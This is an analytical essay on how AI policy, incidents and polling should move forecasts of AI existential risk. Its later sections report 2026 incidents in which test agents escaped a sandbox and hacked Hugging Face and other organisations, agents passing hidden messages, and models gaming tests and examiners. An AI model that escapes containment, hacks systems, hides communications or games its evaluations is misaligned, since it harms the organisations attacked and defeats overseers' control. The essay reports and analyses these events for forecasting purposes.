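The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the Act's duties apply in stages. In June 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, approved a delay to the rules for "high-risk" systems. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments are now in force.

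The delay is not a good reason to raise an existential-risk estimate, because the Act's "high-risk" category covers AI in sensitive uses, such as hiring or deciding who gets public benefits. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind that could plausibly cause a global catastrophe. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that the delay does not directly affect the Commission's powers over the developers of these models.

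The rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule. Developers have had to comply since August 2025, and on 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office gained the power to demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines. Developers of the most advanced models must address risks including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a large company, the maximum is about eleven days' revenue, a much stronger deterrent than New York's fines.

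The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One was about safety, security and outside testing. The other, which went to more than thirty companies, was about copyright and training data, so it should not be counted among enforcement actions that suggest lower existential risk.

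In the autumn the Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer in which their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed a resulting dispute about whether the law covers such cases, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises both sides. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the Act very clearly does not apply to development and testing. A Commission official answered that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could once a model escaped and affected the EU market.

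The EU AI Act covers some of what happens before release, although Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Article 55 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce risks that may come from development as well as from use. They must also notify the European Commission when they know they are developing such a model, according to the Commission's questions and answers on its powers.

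Who is right matters a great deal for existential risk, because many of the scenarios that worry safety researchers begin inside a company, with a model that nobody has released. If the official's reading prevails, the Commission can punish a company after an escape, which gives other companies a reason to be careful. But the Commission would have no way to stop a dangerous test beforehand, and it could not fine anyone after an escape that led to existential catastrophe.

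Enforcement also depends on what the Commission can find out. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in November that companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she adds that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Formal investigations could come next.

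In an open letter that month, organisations asked EU leaders for the money and staff to check developers' claims, since the most demanding duties rest on what developers themselves declare. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, lists the advocacy group Pour Demain among these organisations. It had earlier judged the AI Office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain has a cause to promote, but Virkkunen's own account supports its point about verification.

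A forecaster who doubted in 2024 that the Commission would receive these powers, or use them, has some reason to lower her risk estimate. The Commission was still gathering information in late November 2026, so she should keep most of her doubts about how far it will use them. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Soares (2026) quotes Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a safety group, who expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years. The six months end in early February 2027.

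### Promises by companies

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, included a pledge to pause if the company's safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed that pledge. Under the new version, the company would not hold back on its own without a significant lead over its competitors.

California's SB 53 was already in force by then, but it doesn't prevent this kind of change. It requires a company that alters its published framework to publish the new version with a justification within thirty days, which makes it harder to drop a promise quietly.

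A company is most likely to break this sort of pledge when keeping it would reduce risk the most. Suppose a company is equally likely to face a fierce race or a calm market. In the race, keeping the pledge would cut the risk by 10 points, and the company has a 20% chance of keeping it. In the calm market, keeping it would cut the risk by 2 points, and the chance is 80%. The expected cut is therefore 2 points in the race and 1.6 in the calm market, an average of 1.8. Multiplying the average cut (6 points) by the average chance of keeping the pledge (50%) would give 3 points, which is too high. A forecaster who had worked out each case separately in 2023 would have lowered her estimate less because of the pledge, and would have had to raise it less in 2026.

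The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, addresses existential risk more directly than many binding laws do. The companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI) agreed to monitor their models' abilities and alignment and to prevent them from hacking into other systems. They also promised an internal oversight team, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to supervise the work. But the government cannot enforce the accord. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets up no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose who examines it and how.

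Several important companies are also missing from the accord. Executives from Microsoft and Amazon attended the ceremony but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The accord leaves open the possibility that its measures will later become law.

On 3 December officials met the signatories and set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then. Outsiders can use these dates to check whether the companies take these steps on time. They can easily confirm that a company has hired an auditor, but it will be much harder to tell whether the company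 acts on bad findings.

### Whether the 2023 forecasters changed their minds again

The three concerned experts who cited policy responses in the 2023 study are anonymous, and there is no public record of whether they raised their estimates again after the end of the executive order, the veto of SB 1047 or the loss of Anthropic's pledge.

They would not all have had the same reason to. None of these measures existed when they revised their estimates. The participant who went from 21% to 18% expected useful rules from both the EU and the US. If half of those 3 points came from each, and the US half depended entirely on federal action, the revocation would justify adding back at most 1.5 points. State laws might then justify subtracting some of that again. The participant who went from 25% to 20% was impressed by how seriously people took the risk, and could think they have taken it more seriously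 since. The participant who halved a 60% estimate had hoped that people would coordinate to slow research. An accord with no agreement to slow down does little to fulfil that hope, so this person had the most to reconsider.

The Metaculus forecasts can't show whether people treat good and bad policy news alike, because too much besides US policy changed during 2025. To find out, researchers would have to question the same forecasters before and after both kinds of news.

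### How regulation could raise the risk

So far the chain has treated a failed rule as having no effect on risk, but some rules could do harm. If the forecaster thinks an enforced rule with the wrong aim would raise the risk by 2 points, the expected reduction from the original announcement drops from about 1.3 points to 0.8. A participant in an online discussion of AI policy listed nine ways this might happen. A regulator could require a familiar design when another would be safer, or insist on alignment methods that do not work and draw researchers away from better ones. Licences and paperwork could drive small safety teams out of the field.

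The participant thought the best reply was that regulation would at least slow the development of more capable AI and give safety researchers more time. But regulators might not be able to tell safety research from research that makes AI more capable, and the participant considered safety research much more fragile. This objection applies more strongly to licences for all AI research than to the laws in California and New York, whose main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

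Companies could also move dangerous work to places with weaker rules. Suppose risk is proportional to the amount of work, and a rule halves the risk from work that stays but doubles it for work that leaves. The rule still lowers the total risk unless more than a third of the work moves. If it lowered the risk from the remaining work by only a tenth, it would raise the total risk once more than about 9% moved. Weak rules can therefore raise the total risk even if less work moves, though they also give companies less reason to leave.

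New York and the EU have made it harder for companies to escape their rules by relocating. The RAISE Act applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate in New York, and the AI Act covers models on the European market wherever their developers are based. To escape both laws entirely, a company would have to give up its customers in those places. The laws do less to restrain a company that keeps its most powerful model for internal use elsewhere, or a foreign military project without customers.

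The argument about racing also starts from the limits on jurisdiction. If one country slows its companies, rivals elsewhere can catch up, and the leaders may feel they have less time for caution. Anthropic's revised policy follows this reasoning, since the company would no longer hold back alone unless it had a clear lead. The argument is much stronger against a long pause in a single country than against incident reports and published safety plans, which take up little of a developer's time. An international agreement could avoid the problem, and the EU is again seeking a global pact, but the rival powers would have to trust each other or be able to check compliance.

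When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he argued that its focus on the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. But legislators could have extended the bill to those models, and leaving every model uncovered was hardly safer. His concern is more convincing when a weak measure replaces a strong one. The original FRONTIER Act, a federal safety bill, could have done this by overriding stricter state laws, leaving some developers with fewer obligations than before.

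## Telling a response to the risk from a change in the risk

Forecasts of existential risk can rise after a government adopts a good rule if the danger that prompted the rule has also grown. To explain such a rise, a forecaster has to separate what people have done about a risk from what they have learned about it. Ord drew this distinction in his February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, with an example from climate change.

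The risk from climate change depends partly on how much carbon people emit. Climate scientists use a small set of standard emissions paths, and many of the direst predictions assume the worst one. By 2024 it was clear that the world was on a path with much lower emissions. Ord credited people's response to the threat with bringing emissions below business as usual. This was a causal change, because people's actions lowered the risk.

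The risk also depends on how strongly the climate reacts to carbon dioxide. For about forty years, scientists thought that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would probably warm the planet by 1.5°C to 4.5°C, which left roughly a 1 in 6 chance of even more warming. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has since narrowed the likely range to 2.5°C to 4°C. Extreme warming now looks less likely, so the estimated risk is lower. This change was evidential, because the climate had not become less sensitive and the risk had always been lower than scientists had estimated.

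The two kinds of change are harder to separate than the example suggests. Ord called the standard emissions paths somewhat arbitrary, and nobody had known which one the world would follow. Part of the good news about emissions therefore came from learning where the world was already heading. New evidence can also raise the estimated risk as well as lower it. A reader of the talk noted that the IPCC now expects several kinds of serious harm at lower temperatures than before.

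### Ord's view of AI since 2024

Ord applied the same thinking to three developments in AI, starting with the rise of language models. When he wrote *The Precipice*, the leading systems learned to win games by trial and error, and it was unclear how anyone could teach them human values. Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, including a lot about ethics, and they do not pursue goals by default. The difficulty now is getting what they learned about ethics to guide their behavior. But they also need enormous computing power, which has made once-cautious laboratories dependent on large companies. Ord judged the overall effect on risk to be mixed.

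He thought the race between companies had made things worse. In 2023 Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to challenge Google's search business, and Google merged its two AI laboratories and quickly put new models into products. He worried that these companies would push for riskier releases and resist helpful regulation. He welcomed the growth of government interest, including the executive order, the Bletchley summit and the American limits on chip exports to China that began in October 2022.

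His verdict on AI was "lots of changes, but no clear direction for the overall risk". He had usually rounded his published estimates to the nearest factor of ten, and he said none had changed by that much.

In 2025 an interviewer from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours asked Ord whether his 1 in 10 estimate of the risk from AI had gone up or down. He said he wasn't sure. He thought humanity had been lucky that the easiest way to build capable AI turned out to involve imitating people, and that such accidents had affected safety more than any deliberate attempt to steer AI. If he is right, forecasters should expect discoveries about the technology to change their estimates more than most policy news does.

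Some of that luck was gone by November 2025. In Metacast's *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), Ord said companies were now training language models with reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind the older game-playing systems. It helps models surpass people at programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but it also makes them behave more like agents with goals. He described models that try to work out what an examiner wants to see, and models that write programs that pass the visible tests without doing the task. He found this "quite sad" and not very safe.

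He also thought the case for AI risk was less speculative than in 2020, though progress might still stall and alignment might not be so hard. The Generalist's *Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity* gives his estimate of the total risk this century as roughly one in six, the same as in *The Precipice*.

The AI progress that Ord feared helped to produce the governance he welcomed. By his account, ChatGPT and GPT-4 made people aware of how far AI had come and worried about where it was going, and governments acted soon afterwards.

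### When danger leads to regulation

If growing danger makes both regulation and catastrophe more likely, regulation can be a sign of danger even while it makes catastrophe less likely than it would otherwise be. Similarly, people who ride in an ambulance are more likely to die that week than people who take a bus, although the ambulance improves their chances. Statisticians call this a common-cause problem, and the common cause here is how dangerous AI is, meaning how capable it will become and how hard it will be to control.

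Suppose a forecaster doesn't know whether the danger is high or low, and makes these estimates.

| | Danger is high | Danger is low |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 30% | 70% |
| Chance that strict rules pass | 80% | 30% |
| Risk of catastrophe without the rules | 30% | 4% |
| Risk of catastrophe with the rules | 20% | 2% |

Before any news, she puts the risk at 22% if the danger is high (80% of 20% plus 20% of 30%). If the danger is low, the same calculation gives 3.4%. Weighting these by 30% and 70% gives a forecast of 9.0%.

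Then the rules pass. Legislators were much more likely to pass them if the danger was high, so she should now think high danger more likely:

P(high danger | rules pass) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.24 / 0.45 ≈ 53%

Her new forecast is 11.6% (53.3% × 20% + 46.7% × 2%). That is 2.6 points higher than before, even though the rules cut the risk by a third if the danger is high and by half if it is low.

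The rise is the net effect of two opposite changes. Learning that the danger is probably high would by itself raise her estimate from 9.0% to 13.3%. Knowing that the rules are in place then lowers it to 11.6%. In Ord's terms, the evidential change adds 4.3 points and the causal change removes 1.7.

If the rules had failed, she would have concluded that the danger was probably low and lowered her forecast to 6.8%. But by her own estimates, adopting the rules lowers the risk by 4.4 points. If legislators decided by lottery, so that the result revealed nothing about the danger, her forecast would be 7.4% with the rules and 11.8% without them. Comparing her forecast of 11.6% after the rules passed with 6.8% if they had failed would wrongly suggest that the rules raise the risk by almost five points, because those forecasts also reflect what the result reveals about the danger.

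People can make the same mistake whenever two events share a cause. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) uses the example of how a Democratic win in the next election would affect the chance of a stock market crash. An economy already in trouble might cause both the ruling party's defeat and the crash. It would then be reasonable to forecast a high chance of a crash after a Democratic win, even if the Democrats did nothing to cause it.

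Once the forecaster knows how dangerous AI is, the passage of the rules can only lower her forecast. It falls from 22% to 20% if she knows the danger is high, and from 3.4% to 2% if she knows it is low.

### Why the rules passed

Forecasters can often find out why a rule passed, even though most will never know the danger level for certain. The less the rule's passage depended on the danger, the less they can learn about the danger from it. The following table keeps the chance of strict rules under high danger at 80% and changes only the chance under low danger.

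| Chance of rules if danger is low | Forecast before | Forecast after they pass |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9.0% | 11.6% |
| 60% | 8.6% | 8.5% |
| 80% | 8.3% | 7.4% |

At 60%, the bad news about the danger and the good news about the rules almost cancel out. At 80%, legislators were equally likely to act whether the danger was high or low, so the forecaster learns nothing about the danger, and the good news about the rules lowers her forecast.

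If a new majority in Congress passes an AI law mainly because it won an election, the law provides little evidence about AI, and someone who expects it to work should lower her estimate of the risk. But if officials issue an emergency order after a secret briefing, they may have seen something alarming, and an outsider could reasonably become more worried even if she thinks the order is sensible.

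In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for fear that foreign adversaries would use them for catastrophic cyberattacks. This was reassuring evidence that the administration might act on AI risks, for anyone who had thought it would ignore them. It was also a reason to worry for anyone who suspected that the administration knew more about the models than the public did. It is hard to say which reason should weigh more without knowing what officials had seen.

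The order of the news also matters. Suppose the forecaster first sees a frightening incident, which raises her probability of high danger from 30% to 60%. She now thinks there is an 80% chance that legislators will pass the rules, whatever the true danger, because they are reacting to the same reports she has read. Her forecast jumps from 9.0% to 14.2%. When the rules pass, she treats this as good news and lowers her forecast to 12.8%, which is still higher than the 9.0% she started with.

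In this sequence, she would be wrong to treat the law as another sign of danger, because she would be counting the incident twice, once when she read about it and again when legislators reacted to it. If she applied the original 80% and 30% again after the incident, her probability of high danger would rise to 80% and her forecast to 16.4%.

### The incidents and pauses of 2026

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, gave forecasters an incident of this kind. *The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All* (Pueyo, 2026) reconstructs the attack. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack without its usual restraints. It had put them in a closed environment whose only link to the outside was a server that fetched software. Early on 9 July, the agents attacked that server and controlled it within an hour. They then moved through OpenAI's network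 until they found a machine with internet access.

The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test, and by 11 July they had broken in. The attack ended on 13 July, after more than 17,000 actions. Pueyo reports that neither company noticed for days. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, found in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scoring worked, whereas Pueyo had assumed that they wanted to steal the answers.

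Other laboratories soon reported incidents too. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three companies during security tests, according to news coverage collected in Shapira's *Anthropic's AI Went on a Hacking RAMPAGE, Leopold's Fund CRASH* (2026). By October, the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) reported that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had breached hundreds of corporate and government systems that year.

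In September OpenAI announced that it would pause training its most advanced models because of safety concerns. It also abandoned the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In *AI #188*, the blogger Zvi attributes that decision to alignment failures. Each event gave forecasters evidence about both the danger and how people respond to it.

| Event | About the danger | About the response |
|---|---|---|
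| Attack on Hugging Face | Agents will break into outside systems while working on a narrow task | Neither company noticed for days |
| Disclosures by other laboratories | The behaviour is not peculiar to OpenAI's models | Companies admitted embarrassing failures |
| OpenAI's training pause | OpenAI may have seen more than it has published | It gave up time in a race |
| Withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra | Alignment failures persisted in a new model close to release | OpenAI held back a valuable product |

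How much the attack should change a forecast depends on what the forecaster expected. Pueyo observes that people worried about extinction had predicted that an AI would escape from a closed test environment, so their other predictions now look more likely. That is fair if people who thought the danger was low had not expected an escape. But OpenAI had told its agents to hack and had removed their usual restraints. If skeptics would also have expected agents to overstep their limits in those conditions, the attack gives less reason to favor the worried group's forecasts. Pueyo adds that nobody outside OpenAI knew the exact instructions, and that the agents did not destroy anything.

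Some of the bad news was about OpenAI's security, which the company can improve. Pueyo thinks OpenAI was not even monitoring the test environment. Better monitoring would reduce the risk, but it would not remove the evidence that capable agents will attack other systems when that helps with a task. An agent that no longer escapes because security has improved still has the same inclinations.

The disclosures are also weaker evidence of good faith than they seem. Pueyo infers from the timeline that the FBI knew about the attack before OpenAI did, which may have forced OpenAI to admit it. After that, other companies had more reason to check their records and less to lose from confessing. Companies might be much slower to report the next incident if nobody outside has noticed it.

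OpenAI's pause is the hardest event to classify. A company that stops training its best models loses time and probably money, so the decision suggests real concern. OpenAI also knew far more about its models than outsiders did. If it would have paused only after seeing something alarming, its announcement should raise an outsider's estimate of the danger, as the passage of the rules did in the first example. But OpenAI may have been reacting to events that everyone knew about, and then the pause mostly shows its willingness to respond. Insider.gr's *Θα πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already told staff that he was open to slowing down. Whatever caused the pause, anyone who had heard this should have been less surprised by it.

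A pause lowers the long-run risk only if the company uses the time to fix something or its rivals also slow down. It also does nothing about models that other people control. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist whom the Harvard Gazette interviewed about a study of AI-enabled terrorism, says that developers who use all the available safeguards on a closed model can make it very secure against misuse. He expects most of the danger of a large attack to come instead from poorly protected commercial models and from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

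Casper also says that the year's events have provoked a "reckoning" among the public and policymakers, but Covid is a discouraging precedent for how long that might last. Ord regards the pandemic as a warning shot. Many biosecurity experts had expected a burst of spending on defence against future pandemics before people lost interest, but in his view it never came, since spending was disappointing in Britain and even worse in the United States. He also concluded that countries unite around a common threat for only a few months before politics divides them. The reaction to the AI incidents went further than speeches, since OpenAI paused training and six companies signed the White House accord, but a forecaster should be slow to assume that it will continue.

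### A revision after the attack

Liam Robins, a writer in Washington, DC, published an unusually detailed revision on 6 August 2026, a few weeks after the attack and before OpenAI's September pause. In Robins (2026), *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, he raises his estimate from 3.38% a year earlier. (A copy of the earlier article has a slightly lower figure in its title, *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*.)

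Robins considers eleven claims that would each undermine the case for doom, including that AGI isn't coming soon, that an AI can't physically threaten people, and that developers have a safe process. He gives each claim a probability and combines the probabilities into what he calls his inside view, his estimate before accounting for other people's opinions. That estimate rose from 37.5% to 42.2%.

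His reasons for more worry are about the danger itself. AI agents had improved greatly, and AI had made breakthroughs in mathematics and computer science. He also gave less credence to the idea that more intelligent systems would be morally better, because capable systems had hacked outside databases and exchanged hidden messages while admitting that this was wrong.

His hope comes mainly from how people might respond to the danger. He had feared that AI might go from harmless to deadly in one jump, leaving no time to react. The incidents suggested to him that the danger would emerge gradually, and he saw laboratories and officials taking an interest in preventing more incidents. He gives only a 30% chance that people could identify a misaligned AGI and stop it from taking over, but that is higher than his estimate a year earlier.

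That change comes partly from new evidence. Learning that danger builds up gradually is a discovery about the technology, even though the gradual buildup helps by giving people more time to respond. The interest from laboratories and officials is itself a response, and Robins thinks it is too early to tell whether it will be enough.

He also divides the futures without doom into near misses, where people pull back just in time, and futures that avoid doom by a wide margin. We can use these figures to estimate how much danger and response each changed his inside view.

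| Robins's inside view | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Doom | 37.5% | 42.2% |
| Near miss | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Safe by a wide margin | 55.2% | 43.2% |
| Serious danger (doom or near miss) | 44.8% | 56.8% |
| Chance of pulling back from serious danger | 16% | 26% |

If only the chance of serious danger had changed, Robins's estimate of doom would have risen by about ten points, to 47.6%. The better chance of pulling back lowers that by about five points, to 42.2%. Robins does not make this calculation, and some of his near misses may be due to luck. But the calculation fits his stated reasons well. He thinks that AI has become more dangerous and that people have become more likely to cope, but that the first change outweighs the second.

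Most of the rise in his headline figure comes instead from a change in how he adjusts his inside view. In 2025 he cut it by more than a factor of ten, partly because superforecasters gave low estimates and partly because past predictions of doom had failed. He also took the silence of AI developers and officials as reassurance. He now rejects all of these adjustments except the one for superforecasters. He gives 60% weight to their median of 0.88% for 2050 and 40% to his own estimate of 42.2%, which produces 17.42%.

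The same formula applied to his 2025 inside view gives 15.5%. By this calculation, changes in his inside view over the year account for only about 2 of the 14 points by which he raised his estimate. Robins likewise describes his response to new evidence as modest. The superforecasters' figure is for AI killing at least a tenth of humanity rather than for extinction, but it is so low that the difference can hardly affect the result.

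Robins admits that the 60% weight is largely arbitrary. With an 80% weight, his new estimate would have been 9.1%. When Narayanan and Kapoor reposted their essay in autumn 2026 as Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they wrote that current estimates are no more rigorous than those of 2024. Their objection is a good reason to ignore the second decimal place of 17.42%, and probably the first digit too.

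### Other estimates since July

Several people close to AI gave estimates that autumn without saying whether they had revised them. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate. Harford (2026) reports both figures in *The problem with P(doom)* and wonders whether Hubinger's drew so much attention because it followed the Hugging Face attack. Without an earlier estimate from the same person for the same event, we can't tell whether either man changed his estimate in response to the news.

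Some forecasters have a reason to revise their risk estimates that has little to do with incidents or policy. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Forecasters whose low risk estimates depended on expecting slow progress should therefore raise them.

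A survey from just before the attack could serve as a baseline. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in May and June 2026. The experts gave a 2% chance that AI would cause the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. If the institute asks the same people again and records their reasons, it could show how many changed their forecasts because of the danger and how many because of the reaction to the attack.

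In the meantime, the Forecasting Research Institute has begun to collect forecasts from AI models. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) explains that four leading models estimate the risk of various disasters and that the institute publishes the median. According to its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the models do their own research and repeat the forecasts every week, giving a short reason each time.

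On 10 September their median for an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 6%. A few weeks later Harford gave it as less than 5%. A change in one or two models could have moved the median that far, because the four September estimates ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The drop therefore does not clearly show a response to the calls for a slowdown or OpenAI's pause. The project also started two months after the Hugging Face attack, so it has no forecasts from before it for comparison.

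The models' answers do show how much their risk estimates depend on AI progress. The institute asked each model to assume that AI capabilities in six months would be at the upper end of what it expected, a level it gave AI only a 25% chance of exceeding. On that assumption, the models' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4, which would take the September median from 0.47% to about 0.67%. If a law passed in the same six months, faster progress could therefore raise the forecast even if the law was working as intended.

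## Public concern and expert warnings as evidence

In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, a third of Americans saw a high risk that the growth of AI will lead to human extinction (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). Few of them have studied the question, so a forecaster learns little about the danger itself from their answers. Public concern matters to a forecast mainly because it may push governments to act.

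Pollsters measure at least three things that people call public concern: whether Americans think AI is risky, whether they want rules for it, and how much they care about it when they vote. Most polls cover the first two, which legislators can often ignore.

### Agreement that AI is risky

Since 2021, Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited.

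| Year | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Public concern has grown since 2021, but almost all of the rise came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT made AI familiar. Forecasters in 2024 could already have taken it into account. Pew conducted the latest survey in late June 2026, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, so it can't show how people reacted to the attack.

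Other polls don't show a steady rise either. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. The increase from 2025 to 2026 only returned opinion to about its 2023 level. Among adults under 30, however, the share rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026.

Different pollsters' results are also hard to combine into a trend. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found in February that 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly. The figure was 64% in an AP-NORC poll reported in October (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). These figures are similar despite a summer of alarming incidents, but they are hard to compare because 16% of people in the February survey answered "not sure", while almost everyone in the later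 poll chose a speed. Among those who gave an opinion, the share who said "too fast" was about 75% in February and 65% in the later poll. Differences in question wording probably explain this apparent fall, so the two polls are weak evidence of any change.

People also worry more about other harms than about extinction. In the October poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% of it eliminating many jobs. A government could do a lot to address those worries without doing much to reduce existential risk.

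### Support for rules

Two-thirds of Americans want more regulation of AI and only 12% want less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Support had grown six points since December 2025 and included majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* similarly reports that 65% think the government has done too little to regulate AI.

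Some of this support is for measures that bear on existential risk. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten Americans want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, and about as many want the government to protect workers. In research with SCSP, Gallup found that majorities support independent expert testing and international cooperation.

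In these polls, people can say the government should do more without saying what they would give up for it. Support has limits when a competing aim comes up. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September poll in which most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. But most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. Respondents wanted AI development to slow down, but very few wanted to stop it completely. The poll therefore gives forecasters little reason to expect a long halt.

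Most Americans also doubt that the government can do what they ask of it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Among Democrats the share rose from 54% to 74%, while among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. These changes came after the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, so they may have more to do with who is in power than with AI.

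### How much AI counts at elections

A legislator who wants to keep her seat cares more about how many voters would change their vote over an issue than about how many agree with her. Suppose 66% of her voters want more AI regulation and 12% want less, as in the Navigator poll. If one in a hundred supporters would switch their vote over the issue, she gains 0.66% of the electorate by backing a bill. If one in ten opponents would switch, perhaps because they work in the industry, she loses 1.2%, so she loses votes overall.

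If support grew from 66% to 80%, a politician who backed the bill would still lose more votes than she gained. But if two supporters in a hundred switched their vote to her instead of one, she would gain 1.32% of voters, more than she would lose. So a small rise in how much people care can matter more than a large rise in how many agree. For example, large majorities of Americans have long favoured background checks on all gun sales, but Congress has never required them.

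Polls that measure urgency don't establish how much people care, because voters can call any number of issues urgent. For example, Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports that 77% of registered voters called it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation.

A stricter test is to ask people to name the country's most important problem without giving them a list. Gallup's results have no category for AI, and the closest is "advancement of computers/technology". In Gallup's July table (Gallup, 2026), this category rounded to zero in every month of the year so far except April, when it reached 1%. In July, 28% named the government or poor leadership and 11% the cost of living. In a sample of 1,200, the size of that month's survey, 1% is about twelve people, so April's figure could easily be chance. The table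 can't show whether that summer's incidents raised AI's rank, because Gallup finished the survey before companies disclosed most of them.

The November midterm elections provide stronger evidence that an issue connected with AI can affect votes. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports an exit poll in which 23% of voters called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters. The two articles are probably reporting the same result. According to Asianet Newsable's *Voters Send Sharp Warning As Economic Anxiety Shapes Outcomes* (2026), one polling firm, SSRS, ran the exit polls for a group of media organisations.

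The exit-poll figure of 56% is far higher than Gallup's figures of 1% or less, probably partly because voters could call every issue on the exit poll a crucial or major factor. Nearly nine in ten said this about the cost of living. CBS News (2026) reports that when voters had to pick the single most important issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. The exit poll also asked about data centers, which people can oppose for reasons unrelated to what AI might do.

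Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey in which 65% of Americans opposed building data centers in their communities. When asked to explain their opposition, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills, while 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. In November, voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures that limited data center construction, including an outright ban in Ohio.

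Such limits might lower existential risk a little by slowing the growth of computing power, which would give researchers and governments more time. But companies can build data centers elsewhere, and politicians can satisfy voters who dislike the noise or water use without regulating AI models. The researchers found that opponents of data centers were more likely to plan to vote for Democrats, even after allowing for party loyalty and ideology. They conclude that Democrats now have an electoral reason to put AI regulation on their agenda. However, the survey can't show that the issue changed anyone's vote. And by October AI had not clearly become one party's issue, since few people in the AP-NORC poll thought either party had an advantage in handling it.

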